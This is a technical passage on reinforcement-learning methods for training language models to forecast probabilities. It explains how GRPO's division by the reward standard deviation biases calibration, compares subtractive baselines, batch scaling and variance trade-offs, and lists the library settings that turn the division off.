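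Suppose that outcome k has happened. The algorithm subtracts a baseline bₖ from the score and divides the result by dₖ. Both numbers may depend on the outcome, but neither depends on the response being scored. With g for the gradient of the response's log-probability, the average update is

E[g · (S(p, k) − bₖ) / dₖ] = (1/dₖ) · E[g · S(p, k)] − (bₖ/dₖ) · E[g]

The average of g is zero, so the last term disappears whatever bₖ is. Averaging over the outcomes then gives

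average update = Σₖ [q(k) / dₖ] · E[g · S(p, k)]

The baselines have dropped out, but the divisors remain as weights on the outcomes, and they change the target unless they are all equal.

The baseline must not depend on the report it applies to. In the example with reports of 0.7 and 0.9 and a true probability of 0.7, an extreme case would be to use each report's own expected score as its baseline, −0.21 for 0.7 and −0.25 for 0.9. Both reports would then have an average advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) gives the general condition that a baseline may use other responses to the same question but must be independent of the response it is subtracted from.

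### Remedies that only subtract

Mean-centred GRPO gives each response the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group

Its expected gradient is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, as derived earlier. It needs at least two responses per question and no extra model. It also works for agents that search separately. Given the outcome and the collection of articles, the responses are still independent draws, so one response's reward is a valid baseline for another even if the two agents read different articles.

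Most forecasting projects have chosen this remedy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which trains models to give several possible answers with a confidence for each, also uses it, with 32 responses per prompt. It does so to make learning more stable when a model is extremely miscalibrated.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the others only:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards

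Kool, van Hoof and Welling described the leave-one-out baseline in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models. For a group of G responses, its advantages are G/(G − 1) times those of mean-centred GRPO, which makes the expected gradient exact. If every group has the same size, a developer can get the same effect by changing the learning rate. If the trainer drops responses that time out, groups can differ in size. Mean-centred GRPO then gives smaller groups less weight, while leave-one-out weights all groups equally.

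The name ReMax covers two different baselines. In the original method, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, the model writes one extra response by choosing the most likely token at every step. The trainer scores this "greedy" response and subtracts its reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − reward of the greedy response

In forecasting, the trainer would score the greedy report against the same outcome as the sampled reports. If the greedy report is 0.7, the baseline is −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. The baseline depends on the outcome but not on the sampled response, so the expected gradient is exact.

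The method needs one more response per question, but no value model. When Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with some data moved out of GPU memory, the extra response raised generation time per iteration from PPO's 5.1 seconds to 10.6. Removing the value model cut the time for computing gradients from 52.9 seconds to 25.8. Generation takes a larger share of the time for a search agent like Ye and colleagues', which can make up to 80 rounds of tool calls per forecast. With groups of sixteen, though, the extra greedy response would be only one of seventeen.

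Turtel and colleagues use the name ReMax for a method with a learned baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − predicted reward

They train the predictor by minimizing its squared error. Its input does not include the outcome, so for the two-report question it would learn the average reward, −0.23. The expected gradient is exact here too, as long as the predictor is given the question and not the finished response. If it were also given the report, it could learn each report's expected score, which is the extreme case above. A poor prediction does not change which report training favors. If the predictor's output were −0.5, the average advantages would be +0.29 for the 0.7 report and +0.25 for the 0.9 report, which still differ by the correct 0.04.

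PPO also subtracts a learned prediction, but makes a new one at every token. The advantage of token t is

Aₜ = r − V(question and tokens before t)

where V is the value model. Bereket and Leskovec list this as unbiased, while Huang and colleagues list PPO among the methods that do not meet their condition. The two lists are compatible. Huang and colleagues' condition treats the response as a unit, and PPO's baseline does depend on part of the response. But the prediction for a token uses only the tokens before it, and given those, the average gradient of the next token's log-probability is still zero.

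The value model has no access to the outcome, which is not yet known when the language model writes its forecast. The target would be correct even with that access, since baselines may depend on the outcome. PPO does need a second network and a suitable setting of a parameter called λ. Bereket and Leskovec's result is for λ = 1, which compares each of the value model's predictions with the final reward. Lower settings of λ replace part of that reward with the value model's later predictions, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.

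### One scale for the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* keeps a standard deviation but computes it over all the questions in a training batch. For tasks with several responses per question, it works in two steps:

A′ᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group

Aᵢ = (A′ᵢ − batch mean of A′) / (batch standard deviation of A′ + ε)

The centred rewards of each group add up to zero, so the batch mean in the second step is also zero and only the division has an effect. (Another version samples one response per question and standardizes the rewards with the batch mean and standard deviation directly.)

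The expected gradient is slightly biased, because each question's own rewards are part of the batch. *REINFORCE++* argues that this bias vanishes as the batch grows, and gives the example of 1,024 responses, four for each of 256 questions. The effective-target formula shows that the bias would be small in forecasting. Suppose all 256 questions are like the two-report example, with half of each group reporting 0.7 and half 0.9. The variance of the rewards within a group is 0.0016 if its event happens and 0.0256 if it does not, or 0.0088 on average. If 255 of the questions are at this average, the batch's standard deviation is 0.0937 when the remaining question's event happens and 0.0942 when it does not. The effective target for that question is 0.701, compared with 0.903 when the scale is computed within the group.

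The bias is larger in smaller batches. The same calculation gives a target of 0.72 for 16 questions and 0.73 for 8. A developer could remove the remaining bias by dividing by the standard deviation of earlier batches, which is fixed before the current outcomes enter the calculation.

The questions in a batch also have to resolve more or less independently. If they all depended on one event, the batch's standard deviation would again be 0.04 or 0.16 and the target would return to 0.90. Forecasting datasets often contain related questions. Ye and colleagues have nearly four forecast dates per event, and the outcome is the same for each date. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, an example for the company's training service Tinker, splits one football match into three yes/no questions (a win for either team, or a draw). Its batches contain only 16 questions, so keeping questions about the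 same event in different batches would help if a developer used a batch-wide scale there.

Batch scaling handles mixed rewards better than group scaling in one respect. Penalties for bad formatting raise the batch's standard deviation, which shrinks every forecast's advantage by almost the same factor whether or not a particular event happens.

The case for a batch-wide scale in forecasting is based on the formula, since there is no direct evidence on calibration. *REINFORCE++* tests the method on chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and tool use. In the tool-use test, where a model wrote Python code to solve competition problems, average accuracy was 24.1% with the batch scale and 22.6% with ordinary GRPO. The two runs also used different penalties for drifting from the reference model, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

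### A scale computed from the reports

A developer who wants a separate scale for each question can compute it without using the outcome. The simplest choice is the standard deviation of the reports. The method derived below has not been tested.

Take two reports, a and b, with b the higher and m their midpoint. Under the Brier reward, b scores 2(b − a)(1 − m) more than a if the event happens, and 2(b − a)m less if it does not. The average difference is

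q · 2(b − a)(1 − m) − (1 − q) · 2(b − a)m = 2(b − a)(q − m)

After subtracting the group mean, the higher report has half of this, (b − a)(q − m). The standard deviation of the two reports is (b − a)/2, so dividing by it gives

average advantage of the higher report = 2(q − m)

The expected push is proportional to the true probability q minus the midpoint of the two reports, so it raises the forecasts when the midpoint is too low and lowers them when it is too high. For reports of 0.7 and 0.9 with q = 0.7, the expected push is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, gives +0.4 for this q wherever the midpoint lies.

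With this scale, the distance between the reports cancels, so the average push does not shrink just because the reports are close together. This is one property people want from standardization. The average push does shrink as the midpoint of the reports approaches the truth.

In a large group, the spread of the reports barely depends on any single response, so dividing by it keeps the expected gradient nearly proportional to the true one. In a small group, the divisor depends noticeably on the report being scored, which biases the gradient. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the other report in a group of two is 0.5. A report of 0.6 then gets an average advantage of 0.7, but the correct report of 0.9 gets only 0.4, because it is farther from 0.5 and so makes the divisor larger. Both advantages are positive, so the forecasts still move in the right direction, but improvements far from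 the other report get too little credit.

Leaving each response out of its own scale fixes this. Let dᵢ be the standard deviation of the other responses' reports, and use the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the other rewards) / (dᵢ + ε)

The divisor now depends on neither the outcome nor response i, so for any group of at least three responses, the expected gradient is exactly the true gradient multiplied by the average of 1/(dᵢ + ε). This factor is larger for questions on which the model's reports agree, so those questions get more weight, much as in ordinary GRPO.

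For other scores, or for more than two outcomes, the trainer can use the known scoring formula to compute what the group's standard deviation would have been under each possible outcome, then divide by the plain average of these values. In the two-report example, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.16, and their average is 0.10, which is also the standard deviation of the two reports. The average must not give extra weight to the outcome that happened.

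These scales are independent of the outcome only if the responses share the same evidence, a condition that the purely subtractive remedies do not need. Suppose an event is sometimes announced early if it is going to happen, and half of an agent's searches find the announcement. Those responses report 0.95 and the others 0.5. If the event is not going to happen, there is no announcement to find, and all the reports are between 0.45 and 0.55. The reports therefore vary much more before a "yes" than before a "no", so dividing by their spread gives "yes" outcomes too little weight. The agent would learn to report too low a probability when its search misses the announcement. Mean-centred GRPO or leave-one-out is safer for search agents.

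### A large ε

The last option is to keep GRPO's formula and raise the constant ε. This weakens the distortion but never removes it, and ε has to be very large to work well. In the two-report example, lowering the effective target to 0.71 requires an ε of about 2.4, fifteen times the larger of the two spreads. With ε that large, the denominator is almost constant, so the method is effectively mean-centred GRPO with a smaller step. Switching off the division achieves the same thing without a constant to tune.

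### The remedies applied to one example

The table applies the remedies to a group with two reports, 0.7 and 0.9, when the true probability is 0.7. The advantages are averages over the two outcomes. The effective target is calculated for a large group split equally between the two reports.

| Method | Expected gradient | Advantage of 0.7 | Advantage of 0.9 | Effective target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
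| GRPO with the division | Biased | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | Proportional | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | Exact | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| ReMax, greedy report of 0.7 | Exact | 0 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Learned baseline of −0.23 (PPO, or Turtel and colleagues' ReMax) | Exact | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Batch-wide scale, 256 similar questions | Very slightly biased | +0.21 | −0.21 | 0.70 |
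| Standard deviation of the reports | Proportional in large groups | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| GRPO with ε = 0.1 | Biased | −0.015 | +0.015 | 0.81 |
| GRPO with ε = 1 | Biased | +0.014 | −0.014 | 0.72 |

The leave-one-out advantages are twice those of mean-centred GRPO because the group has two members. The exact methods can give different numbers for a single group and still agree on average over the groups the model might produce. With ReMax, the 0.7 report has an advantage of zero because it matches the greedy report, but the gap between the two reports' advantages is the correct 0.04.

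With ε = 0.1, the 0.9 report still does better, but by so little that a developer might think the problem was gone.

### Settings in training libraries

Developers who use a library's GRPO without changing its settings usually get the division. The table shows how to turn it off.

| Library | Scale in the standard GRPO setup | Setting that turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | Group standard deviation | `scale_rewards=False` |
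| verl | Group standard deviation | `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
| AReaL (inclusionAI) | Batch standard deviation | `adv_norm.std_level: null` |

In TRL, `scale_rewards="batch"` subtracts group means and divides by the batch-wide standard deviation. Hugging Face warns that without any scaling, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw rewards and the composition of the batch. Setting `loss_type="dr_grpo"` only changes how the loss accounts for response length, so removing the scaling also requires `scale_rewards=False`.

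The verl documentation lists its standard-deviation switch as one of three changes that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO. The other two concern response length and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Only the standard-deviation switch affects which forecast probability the update rewards.

The name "GRPO" can also refer to different ways of computing the scale. inclusionAI's *GRPO Series*, part of the documentation for its AReaL library, describes its GRPO settings as the original formulation, but those settings compute the mean and standard deviation over the batch, whereas *DeepSeekMath* computed them over the group. If a paper says only "we used GRPO", readers can't tell which scale was used. AReaL's PPO settings also use a batch-wide standard deviation, so in practice PPO may combine a learned baseline with the small bias of batch scaling.

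Thinking Machines' forecasting example for Tinker specifies the Brier reward and a group size of 32 but not the formula for the advantages, so a developer should check the code before a long run. The example's results show no sign that the forecasts collapsed to the extremes. After training, the open model Qwen3.8-27B was right on 75.3% of the validation forecasts and had an average reward of 0.829, where the reward is one minus the squared error. A model with the same accuracy that reported only 1% or 99% would score 0.758. However, the run used only 2,048 groups, so it may have been too short for a collapse even if the advantages were divided by the standard deviation.

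## What dropping the division costs in variance and stability

Dividing by the standard deviation can speed up training when every answer is either right or wrong, so dropping the division may slow training. In forecasting, updates without the division become mostly noise once the reports are nearly correct. The division seems to avoid this noise, but only by changing what the model learns.

### The division as an adaptive step size

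*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which expands a 2025 workshop paper, gives the most developed argument for the division. The argument starts from curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A large step can overshoot where the curvature is high, so a standard rule in optimization is to set the step size to one over the curvature.

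Ge and colleagues prove that if a model answers a question correctly with probability s, the curvature of the objective for that question is at most a constant times the variance of its reward, s(1 − s). The objective is therefore nearly flat for a question that the model almost always or almost never gets right, and training can take larger steps on it. A second bound, which holds in a small region around the current weights, is proportional to the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each question a step size suited to its curvature.

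Their convergence result is for a simplified model in which each question has exactly one correct response, with a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0. The log-probabilities are linear in the weights, apart from normalization, and each step uses the exact gradient for one randomly chosen question. The theorem also assumes that questions are orthogonal, meaning a step on one question does not affect the others. Ge and colleagues call this assumption mild in their workshop abstract.

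Under these assumptions, they bound how large the gradient can remain after T steps. The bound with the division equals the bound without it multiplied by

C(T) = 5/2 × average standard deviation of the rewards

where the average runs over questions and steps. The division improves the bound if C(T) is below 1, which requires an average standard deviation below 0.4. If all questions had the same success rate, it would have to be below 20% or above 80%. A smaller bound is a better guarantee, but it does not prove that training is faster.

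The experiments therefore matter more. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with groups of eight responses and three random seeds. All three methods subtracted the group mean and used the learning rate that worked best without a divisor.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
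| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The advantage over using no divisor appeared after about 100 steps, when success rates began to differ between questions. It reached 7 points on the harder problems at step 300, then fell to 3. C(T) was below 1 from the start, even while the three methods performed equally well, so a value below 1 does not guarantee a visible gain.

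The benefit also depended on the training set. For a seven-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, final accuracy was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it. On a harder training set, the held-out test score was about 6 points higher with the division, but that comparison used only one seed.

The orthogonality assumption held well early in training and less well later. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that doesn't need it. IS-GRPO samples questions in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two effects cancel on average, so the expected update points in the true direction.

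### Why random outcomes break the argument

An adaptive step size changes how far the model moves on a question, but not the direction. Dividing by the standard deviation works this way in mathematics, where a question has one standard deviation for a given policy. A forecasting question has one for each outcome, such as 0.04 and 0.16 in the example with reports of 0.7 and 0.9, so the division can also change the direction. Curvature can't depend on which outcome occurred, because it is a property of the expected reward, which already averages over the outcomes.

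The curvature argument therefore supports giving each forecasting question its own scale, but not one that depends on the outcome. A divisor computed from the reports, or from the score spread averaged over all possible outcomes, would keep some of the adaptive effect without changing the target.

IS-GRPO suggests another option, though nobody seems to have tested it on forecasts. Each training question has one recorded outcome, so a trainer could sample questions in proportion to the score spread under that outcome. In the two-report example, the spread is four times as large when the event does not happen, so the trainer would sample each such question four times as often as one whose event happened. The division would then give each of those samples a quarter of the weight, and the outcomes would again count in the true ratio of 7 to 3. The trainer would have to estimate the spreads from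 earlier groups, so the sampling would only approximately cancel the effect of the division.

Ge and colleagues describe Bereket and Leskovec's results as a trade-off in which removing the division improves calibration but slows optimization. A calculation for closely spaced reports shows the size of this trade-off.

### How many questions it takes to see a small error

Suppose the reports cluster around m with a standard deviation of s, and the reward is the Brier reward. A report z standard deviations above m then has a mean-centred advantage of approximately

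2s · z · (Y − m)

Averaged over outcomes, this is 2s · z · (q − m), which is the signal. Its standard deviation over outcomes is 2s · |z| · √(q(1 − q)), which is the outcome noise. Over N similar questions with independent outcomes, the signal adds up in proportion to N and the noise in proportion to √N. They are equal when

N = q(1 − q) / (q − m)²

For q = 0.7 and m = 0.65, this gives 0.21/0.0025, or 84 questions. With 84 questions, the total update still has roughly a one-in-six chance of pointing the wrong way. Making the signal twice as large as the noise takes four times as many questions, or 336.

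With the division, the signal is (2q − 1) · z, as in the linear-score formula, and the noise is 2|z| · √(q(1 − q)), so

N = 4q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

This is 5.25 for q = 0.7, whatever the model currently reports. About five questions, instead of 84, are enough, but the signal always pushes the reports toward 1.

Without the division, the total update raises the reports if the events happened more than 65% of the time, so getting the direction right requires distinguishing a frequency of 70% from one of 65%. The division lowers that threshold to 50%, which is much easier to distinguish from 70%. The next table extends the comparison to other reports, again for q = 0.7.

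| Reports close to | Questions needed without the division | Questions needed with it | Direction of the push with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3 | 5 | Right |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | Right |
| 0.60 | 21 | 5 | Right |
| 0.65 | 84 | 5 | Right |
| 0.69 | 2,100 | 5 | Right |
| 0.75 | 84 | 5 | Wrong |
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | Wrong |

When the reports are far too low, the update has a clearer signal without the division. The division helps only for reports between 0.5 and 0.7, and there it doesn't indicate when to stop.

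The slow part of training is correcting small errors, which matter least. Reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 worsens the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, while reporting 1 worsens it by 0.09. The number of questions needed to detect an error is 0.21 divided by this average difference in score, so only errors that barely affect the score take thousands of questions to detect.

Real questions differ, and a model learns from many kinds at once. The calculation applies to a consistent error on one kind of question, such as reported probabilities that are five points too low for close elections. Forecasts of the same event on different dates share an outcome, so they do not count as separate questions.

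### Larger groups or more questions

Huang and colleagues derive a formula for the noise in an update based on N questions with G responses each:

variance = H / (N · G) + (G − 1) · C / (N · G)

H is the variance from a single response, and C is the covariance between two responses to the same question. As G grows, the first term goes to zero but the second approaches C/N. In forecasting, C includes the outcome noise that the whole group shares.

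Suppose the reports are normally distributed with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05, the true probability is 0.7, and the baseline is the mean of the other rewards. We can then measure how strongly each update pushes the average report upward and calculate how many questions it takes for the signal to equal the noise.

| Group size | Questions needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 141 | about 560 |
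| 8 | 108 | about 870 |
| 16 | 95 | about 1,530 |
| Very large | 84 | |

Going from 4 to 16 responses per question cuts the number of questions by a third but nearly triples the number of responses. If new questions are available, using the computation on them is more efficient. Large groups make more sense when questions are scarce, or when preparing a question takes much more resources than sampling another response.

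### Which baseline removes the most noise

According to *Back to Basics*, a baseline reduces variance when it has a high covariance with the gradient estimate. In forecasting, the outcome raises or lowers the whole group's rewards together, so a good baseline should rise and fall with them.

The group mean, the leave-one-out mean and ReMax's greedy baseline automatically remove the luck shared by all responses to a question, but a value model that isn't given the outcome can't. In the example with reports around 0.65, the value model learns to predict the average reward, about −0.215. The average response beats this prediction by 0.09 if the event happens and falls short by 0.21 if it doesn't. By comparison, moving a report by one standard deviation changes its reward by only about 0.035 if the event happens and 0.065 if it doesn't.

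The luck cancels on average, but it adds noise in a finite group. The next table shows about how many questions it takes for the signal to equal the noise in the same example.

| Baseline | 4 sampled responses | 16 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 263 |
| Value model that predicts the average reward | 316 | 142 |
| Greedy response one standard deviation from the average report | 148 | 100 |
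| Group mean or leave-one-out mean | 141 | 95 |
| Greedy response equal to the average report | 127 | 95 |

No baseline can bring the number below 84, because a baseline does not change the average update for a given outcome.

The greedy baseline relies on a single extra response, which may be unusual. If the trainer instead added that response to a group of four and used the leave-one-out mean, it would need 127 questions, the same as with an ideal greedy response. ReMax is therefore no less noisy here for the same number of responses.

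The value model's disadvantage grows as the reports converge, because the shared luck stays the same while the differences between rewards shrink. The disadvantage disappears when the reports are centred on 0.5, since both outcomes then give the same average reward. A developer could also remove the luck by giving the value model the outcome as an input, without changing the target.

This disadvantage may be small in practice. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments, PPO was nearly as well calibrated as the leave-one-out method and mean-centred GRPO. The learned baseline did well on Turtel and colleagues' prediction-market questions, though at a higher learning rate.

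Li and colleagues proved that, for a choice between two responses with positive rewards, the greedy baseline reduces variance compared with no baseline whenever the better response has a probability of at most one half. It can increase the variance once that response dominates. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and the model already chooses the better response 90% of the time. The variance of the gradient with respect to the model's log-odds is then 0.0009 without a baseline and 0.073 with the greedy one. Using the average reward as the baseline has the same drawback. Forecasting is different because, without a baseline, the luck shared by the forecasts enters every update in full.

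Huang and colleagues also measured the noise directly while training a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They divided the variance by the squared size of the average gradient to make methods with different scales comparable. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Noise relative to signal (× 10,000) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.74 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.67 |
| ReMax | 1.63 |
| GRPO with the division | 1.43 |
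| Variance-optimal baseline | 1.34 |

The first three methods differ little, but the mathematics rewards contain no shared luck, so the experiment doesn't test the main disadvantage of a value model in forecasting. GRPO's lower number also isn't evidence for using the division on forecasts, because the measure compares each method's noise with its own average gradient, whether or not that gradient points in the right direction. By the same kind of measure, the standardized forecasting update looks 16 times better at m = 0.65, since it needs about 5 questions instead of 84.

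The variance-optimal baseline is an average of the other responses' rewards, weighted by the squared size of their gradients. It is only subtracted from the reward, so it preserves the incentive to forecast truthfully. But for reports spread symmetrically around m, the weighted average is almost the same as the ordinary one, so using it would reduce variance only slightly.

### Keeping the scale under control

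The mean-centred advantages are proportional to the spread of the reports. For example, suppose one question has reports of 0.55 and 0.85 and another has reports of 0.69 and 0.71. If both events happen, the higher report gets an advantage of 0.09 in the first group and 0.006 in the second. The first question therefore has 15 times the weight, although the average report is 0.70 for both. Dividing by the standard deviation would make both advantages 1.

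Giving more weight to questions with widely spread reports is often reasonable, because some of those reports are far from the truth. But a few such questions can dominate a batch. Removing the division also makes any penalty for drifting from the reference model stronger relative to the reward. If the typical score spread is 0.1, the advantages become about ten times smaller, so a developer may need to lower the penalty's coefficient by a similar factor.

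As the reports converge, the advantages shrink on every question, but the optimizer's steps may shrink much less. Ge and colleagues note that AdamW, a common optimizer that adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, largely cancels any constant rescaling. It can therefore keep taking sizeable steps late in training, even though the gradient is mostly noise.

Lowering the learning rate helps with this. Huang and colleagues derive a rule that multiplies the learning rate by

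N · SNR / (1 + N · SNR)

where N is the number of questions in the batch and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the variance from one response. When the reports move from 0.65 to 0.69 and the truth is 0.7, the squared signal falls by a factor of 25 while the noise barely changes, so the rule reduces the learning rate by up to that factor. In their mathematics tests, it matched or improved accuracy with leave-one-out, ReMax and GRPO.

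The Brier and log rewards need the same number of questions for one tight cluster, because the scoring rule's weight function multiplies signal and noise equally. They differ when reports are extreme. If the model reports about 0.95 and the event doesn't happen, raising the report by 0.01 lowers the Brier reward by about 0.02 and the log reward by about 0.2, so a few confident misses can dominate an update based on the log reward.

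Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on ReMax's variance that grows with the square of the largest possible absolute reward. This maximum is 1 for the Brier score and about 4.6 for the log score with reports from 1% to 99%, so the bound is about 21 times higher for the log score. Typical variances may differ by much less.

### A large run without the division

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes a successful training run by Mantic, a forecasting company. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Research agents collected information on each question, and the model then made its forecast from this fixed material. Mantic subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation.

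Training with the Brier reward was more stable than with the log reward. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier reward is bounded and gives less noisy gradients, but published no measurements of the difference. Mantic used groups of eight and a batch size of 64. Forecasts almost never tied, so even a small group nearly always contained differences to learn from.

The model's average score on unseen questions from a 2025 tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. This is a log score, rescaled so that always reporting 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. In other words, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Without the research material and Mantic's forecasting tools, the score rose by only about 3 points.

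Some training questions covered later months than the test questions, so the model may have learned about events relevant to the test. Mantic also did not report a run with the division. Its result therefore shows that a large model can train well without the division, but not how much dropping it contributed.

Mantic found that larger batches tended to destabilize training. This is unexpected, since more questions should reduce outcome noise, and Mantic does not explain it. Mantic also mentions another source of instability. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which biases the updates. Mantic corrected for this by reweighting the advantages. Dropping the division does not fix such problems or prevent the garbled text that led Turtel and colleagues to add guard-rails.

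### When the division magnifies trivial differences

Keeping the division can also make training unstable. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. Wang added a reward for predicting the next observation. This second reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy at each step, so it could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

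If all four attempts at a task fail, they get the same success reward, so only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions can differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges these differences to the usual scale. If the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation, its coefficient cancels out. When Wang varied the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. Without the division, the advantages were about 0.1. The normalized advantages can be as large as 7 to 9 because the software standardized over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values.

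The agents learned to stay in situations where they could predict everything. They then succeeded less often, so more groups contained only failed attempts and the prediction reward became even more important. The name "dark room" comes from an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room. The table shows the success rates of the four-billion-parameter model near the end of training.

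| | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 51.6% |

The collapse required both the prediction reward and the division. It also occurred with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and with groups of 8 and 16. When Wang removed the division after a collapse, the agent did not recover. PPO, leave-one-out and REINFORCE++ did not collapse with the same prediction reward. Most of these runs used a single seed, and all the main ones used one family of models, but the drop from about 50% to 1% is much larger than the differences between seeds in the ordinary runs.

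Wang sees this as a limit to Ge and colleagues' argument. In their model, a group where every answer is wrong contributes nothing to the update because its rewards don't vary. But a small extra reward gives the same group full-sized advantages. The results in the table also don't show that the division is needed for good performance on ALFWorld. When Wang tested the final models without a prediction reward on 140 tasks, the one trained without the division solved 57.9% and the matched one trained with it solved 42.9%.

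This failure differs from the one in forecasting. In a group of failed attempts, better predictions earn a higher total reward, so the division ranks the attempts correctly, but it gives their tiny differences as much weight as the difference between success and failure in other groups. Unlike these attempts, forecasts share a random outcome, so the division can rank the wrong report highest even when the forecasting score is the only reward.

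A forecasting system can have both problems. Suppose eight responses all report 0.70, and one loses 0.001 of reward for being slightly too long. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference into an advantage of −2.47, as it did when one response reported 0.71 and seven reported 0.70. Without the division, the advantage is about −0.0009, so the length penalty stays as small as the developer intended.
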